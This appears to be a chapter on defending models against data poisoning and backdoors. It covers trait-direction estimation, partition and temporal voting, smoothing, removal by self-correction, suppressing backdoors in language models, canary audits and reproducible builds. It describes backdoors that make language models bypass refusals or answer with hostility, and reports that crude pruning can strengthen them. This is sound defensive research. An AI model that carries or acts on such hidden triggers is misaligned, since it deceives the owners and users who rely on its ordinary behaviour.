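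### Finding a trait without knowing what it is

Subliminal learning leaves no trigger to search for, and an owner who doesn't know the trait can't test for it directly. In October 2026, Egan and colleagues presented a method that looks for whatever several datasets from the same source have in common. The owner fine-tunes the same base model separately on each dataset and records the changes in its weights, $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_m$. A teacher's hidden trait should affect all of these changes in much the same way, while the skills in the data should affect them to different degrees. The estimate of the trait's direction is

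$$\hat u=\frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\|S^{-1}\bar\Delta\|}$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $S$ records how much the changes vary from one dataset to another. Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ plays down the directions that vary most.

Suppose three datasets move the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 in the trait's direction and by 2, 6 and 10 in the direction of a useful skill. The averages are 1 and 6, so the average change mostly reflects the skill. The variances are 0.02 and 10.67. Dividing each average by the corresponding variance gives 50 for the trait and 0.56 for the skill, so the estimate now points almost entirely in the trait's direction.

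Egan and colleagues tried this on datasets for ten tasks, such as continuing lists of minerals or summarising news. A teacher model that had been told to love a particular animal wrote the datasets. They computed the direction from nine tasks and used it to remove the trait from a model trained on the tenth. The animal preference disappeared, and performance on the task stayed about the same. When they moved the weights much too far in the same direction, the model mentioned the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so an owner could identify the trait this way.

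The formula produces a direction even when there is no hidden trait, so the owner has to check what that direction does. The owner would also need several varied datasets from the same teacher. If a supplier sells it only one, it has nothing to compare. All the experiments used one 7-billion-parameter model and preferences that didn't depend on a password.

### Voting over separately trained models

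Some defences work whether or not anyone can detect the attack. Voting is the simplest of these to prove effective. The owner divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and uses the answer that most of the models give. An altered record can affect only the model trained on the part that contains it.

Suppose a bank trains nine models, and seven of them reject an application while two approve it. If a supplier has altered records in two of the parts, the worst it can have done is change two votes, and a change of two would leave the result at five to four for rejection. With three parts altered, the result could be four to five. In general, if the winning answer has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up $v_2$, the result is safe as long as the number of altered parts $r$ satisfies

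$$r<\frac{v_1-v_2}{2}$$

The bank can calculate this from the votes it sees, without knowing which parts are clean. The guarantee covers every kind of alteration, including hidden triggers and kinds nobody has invented yet. It means only that the answer is the same as it would have been without the alterations, and that answer may still be wrong. The guarantee also requires the training to be repeatable, with a fixed random seed for each part.

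A supplier who altered 1,000 records at random would have poisoned all nine parts, and the guarantee would not hold. Using more parts doesn't solve this by itself, because each model then trains on less data. Khaddaj and colleagues note that the best-known voting defence, by Levine and Feizi, can protect against only a small number of altered examples while staying reasonably accurate. Many useful features appear in just a few examples, and a small part may contain none of those examples.

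Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, divide the data by date instead. Their method tolerates any number of altered records, provided the attack doesn't last too long. An attack lasting two months can affect two models if each model trains on a single month, or three if each trains on two consecutive months. The owner trains one new model each month and lets the most recent ones vote, so the method doesn't require retraining everything.

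This works only if the attacker can't choose the dates. Wang and Feizi suggest using the time when the owner first saw each record, which would put everything the bank bought in one delivery into the same part. Dividing the data by supplier would apply the same idea more directly. One dishonest supplier could then change only one vote, however many records it had altered. A bank with only one supplier couldn't use this method, because it would have only one vote.

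### Adversarial training and random noise

Adversarial training helps against poisoning when the owner knows roughly which changes to train against. For example, if no training image was changed by more than $\varepsilon$, adversarial training with a budget of $2\varepsilon$ can undo the stability attack. But a backdoor trigger may be a much larger change, such as a visible patch, and a model that resists small changes can still respond to it. Tao and colleagues cite earlier evidence that making a model robust to adversarial examples does little to remove backdoors.

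A variant for language models searches for worst-case changes to the model's internal activations instead of its input, so the owner doesn't have to guess what the trigger looks like. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that this method improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

Randomised smoothing takes a vote over a model's answers on many noisy copies of an input, so it works if the model is right on most inputs close to the original. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out that an attacker can plant wrong answers on all of those nearby inputs. The model then gives the attacker's answer on all the noisy copies, while its accuracy on the whole population hardly changes. The paper cites a 2024 result showing that poisoned data can cause this even when the training is honest.

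Both methods substantially reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) reports that a network had 84% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training and 74% with smoothing. Ordinary training usually gives about 95%. A third method, which proves limits on the network's output for every small change to the input, reached only 36%.

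### Removal without detection

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues replace noisy copies of the input with questions about entirely different inputs. They start from an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but is wrong on some unknown 15% of inputs. To find $37+45$, a user picks a random number, say 20, and asks the program for $37+20$ and $45-20$. The program answers 57 and 25, then adds them to get 82. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program is always wrong about $37+45$.

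A similar method works for a model whose correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. To score a suspicious application $x^*$, the owner picks two random points $x$ and $x'$ on a straight line with it, at distances $t$ and $t'$. The estimate is

$$\hat y=\frac{t'f(x)-t\,f(x')}{t'-t}$$

If the distances are 3 and 5 and the model's scores are 7 and 11, the estimate is $(35-33)/2=1$. The calculation doesn't use the model's score for $x^*$, so anything the attacker has planted there doesn't affect the estimate. Each point is chosen so that, by itself, it looks like a random member of the population. The model is accurate on most of the population, so both scores are probably good, and taking the median over several pairs protects against the occasional bad one.

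This method works on backdoors that no efficient test can detect, and it only needs to query the model. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of features, but small errors do, because two random points in a high-dimensional space tend to be at nearly the same distance, so the formula divides by a small number. With 20 features, the basic theorem guarantees an answer within 0.1 only if the model's scores are within 0.00025 of the correct ones on most inputs. A refined version does better if the noise in the correct answers is harmless. Errors grow much faster for more complicated polynomial functions.

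A backdoor in this work is any way of choosing, from all the models that are accurate on the population, one that suits the attacker. This definition includes poisoned data. But the owner needs honest test examples to check that the model is accurate, and a bank that bought all its records from one supplier wouldn't have any.

The theorems require that the attacker not control the relationship between inputs and correct answers, and that the owner know this relationship is simple. They cover linear and polynomial functions, and a class that includes small decision trees, with further conditions on how the inputs are distributed. Loan defaults are much less orderly, and nobody has shown that photographs or language meet similar conditions. If the relationship is linear, a bank with enough trustworthy records could simply train a new linear model instead. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore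 describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

### Suppressing a backdoor inside the model

Researchers have tried more practical repairs for language models, though without guarantees. *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"), a Russian trade-press article (Antipov, 2026), describes three. One removes the directions in a fine-tuned add-on through which the trigger appears to act, and it reduced the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to below 10%. Another adds several specialised blocks before training, steers the bad behaviour into one of them and then switches that block off. In most tests, it reduced the success rate from 100% to between 0% and 10%.

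The third test is the most relevant to an owner who doesn't know the trigger. The owner makes several copies of the suspicious model, plants a different backdoor in each, and looks for internal components that all of these backdoors use. Suppressing those components and briefly retraining on ordinary tasks also weakened the original backdoor. This assumes that the unknown backdoor works the same way as the planted ones.

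Repairs of this kind can be quick. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built patches for fine-tuned add-ons within 20 seconds. The patches suppressed five kinds of backdoor on three models with little effect on normal performance. The method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), however, works only after somebody has identified the trigger, and its tests didn't establish whether the backdoor might return during later training.

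Cruder repairs can make a backdoor more effective. When Hughes and colleagues deleted half of the attention heads in their models, the success rate of backdoors designed to bypass refusals fell from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. When they deleted 90% of a model's parts, the success rate of backdoors that made its answers hostile rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%, even though the model did no better than guessing on the knowledge test.

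### What a passed test establishes

Standard robustness tests report an average, which can hide a few very weak places. In November 2026, Jung and Szyller proposed looking for those places by planting canaries, which are training examples the auditor deliberately mislabels. They chose pictures that a reference model could easily be pushed into misclassifying, gave each one the most likely wrong label, and trained a new model with a standard defence. Then they checked whether a slight change to each picture would make the new model give the correct label.

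When 1% of CIFAR-10 was turned into canaries, an adversarially trained network learned the wrong label for 67% of them. Changes of up to 8 steps of brightness reversed 91.1% of those. The network looked much stronger in the usual test, where attacks of the same size succeeded on only 36.8% of ordinary pictures. In models with certified robustness, no change within a certified radius reversed a canary, but the radii were far smaller around canaries, averaging 0.061 under smoothing, compared with 0.449 for ordinary pictures.

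The auditors picked pictures near the boundary between two classes and then tried to restore the answer that the rest of the training data supports, so 91.1% isn't an estimate of how often the model would fail in use. The audit also assumes an adversary who can't change the training data. An owner whose model passes learns that it is robust around the canaries, but not whether a supplier has planted a trigger elsewhere.

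The idea could still be useful against poisoning. An owner could plant several kinds of harmless backdoors in a copy of the data and count how many the screening method catches. If it misses most of them, a clean result on the real data means little. If it catches them all, a clean result is good evidence that the real data contains no attacks of those kinds, but a perturbation designed to avoid that screen could still get through.

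### Records of origin and control of the seed

The bank can protect itself from the white-box undetectable backdoor of 2022 by drawing its own random numbers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* notes that this backdoor applies only to networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Drawing its own numbers does not protect the bank from a data supplier, who does not need to control the random seed.

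Records of where data came from let the owner split the data among models that vote, trace a suspicious example to its source, or retrain without one supplier's contribution and see what changes. They can't show that a supplier was honest. Keeping them takes little work compared with training thousands of models, provided the owner does so from the start.

Software developers can make their builds reproducible, so that anyone can repeat each step and check that the result matches. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) recommends this for AI models, together with a chain of cryptographic hashes, because a compromised build system can reinsert a backdoor after someone has removed it. A bank that stored its data, code and random seed could have an independent team repeat the training and compare the weights. A match would be strong evidence that nobody had tampered with the model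 after training, but if the supplier had poisoned the data, the second model would contain the same backdoor.
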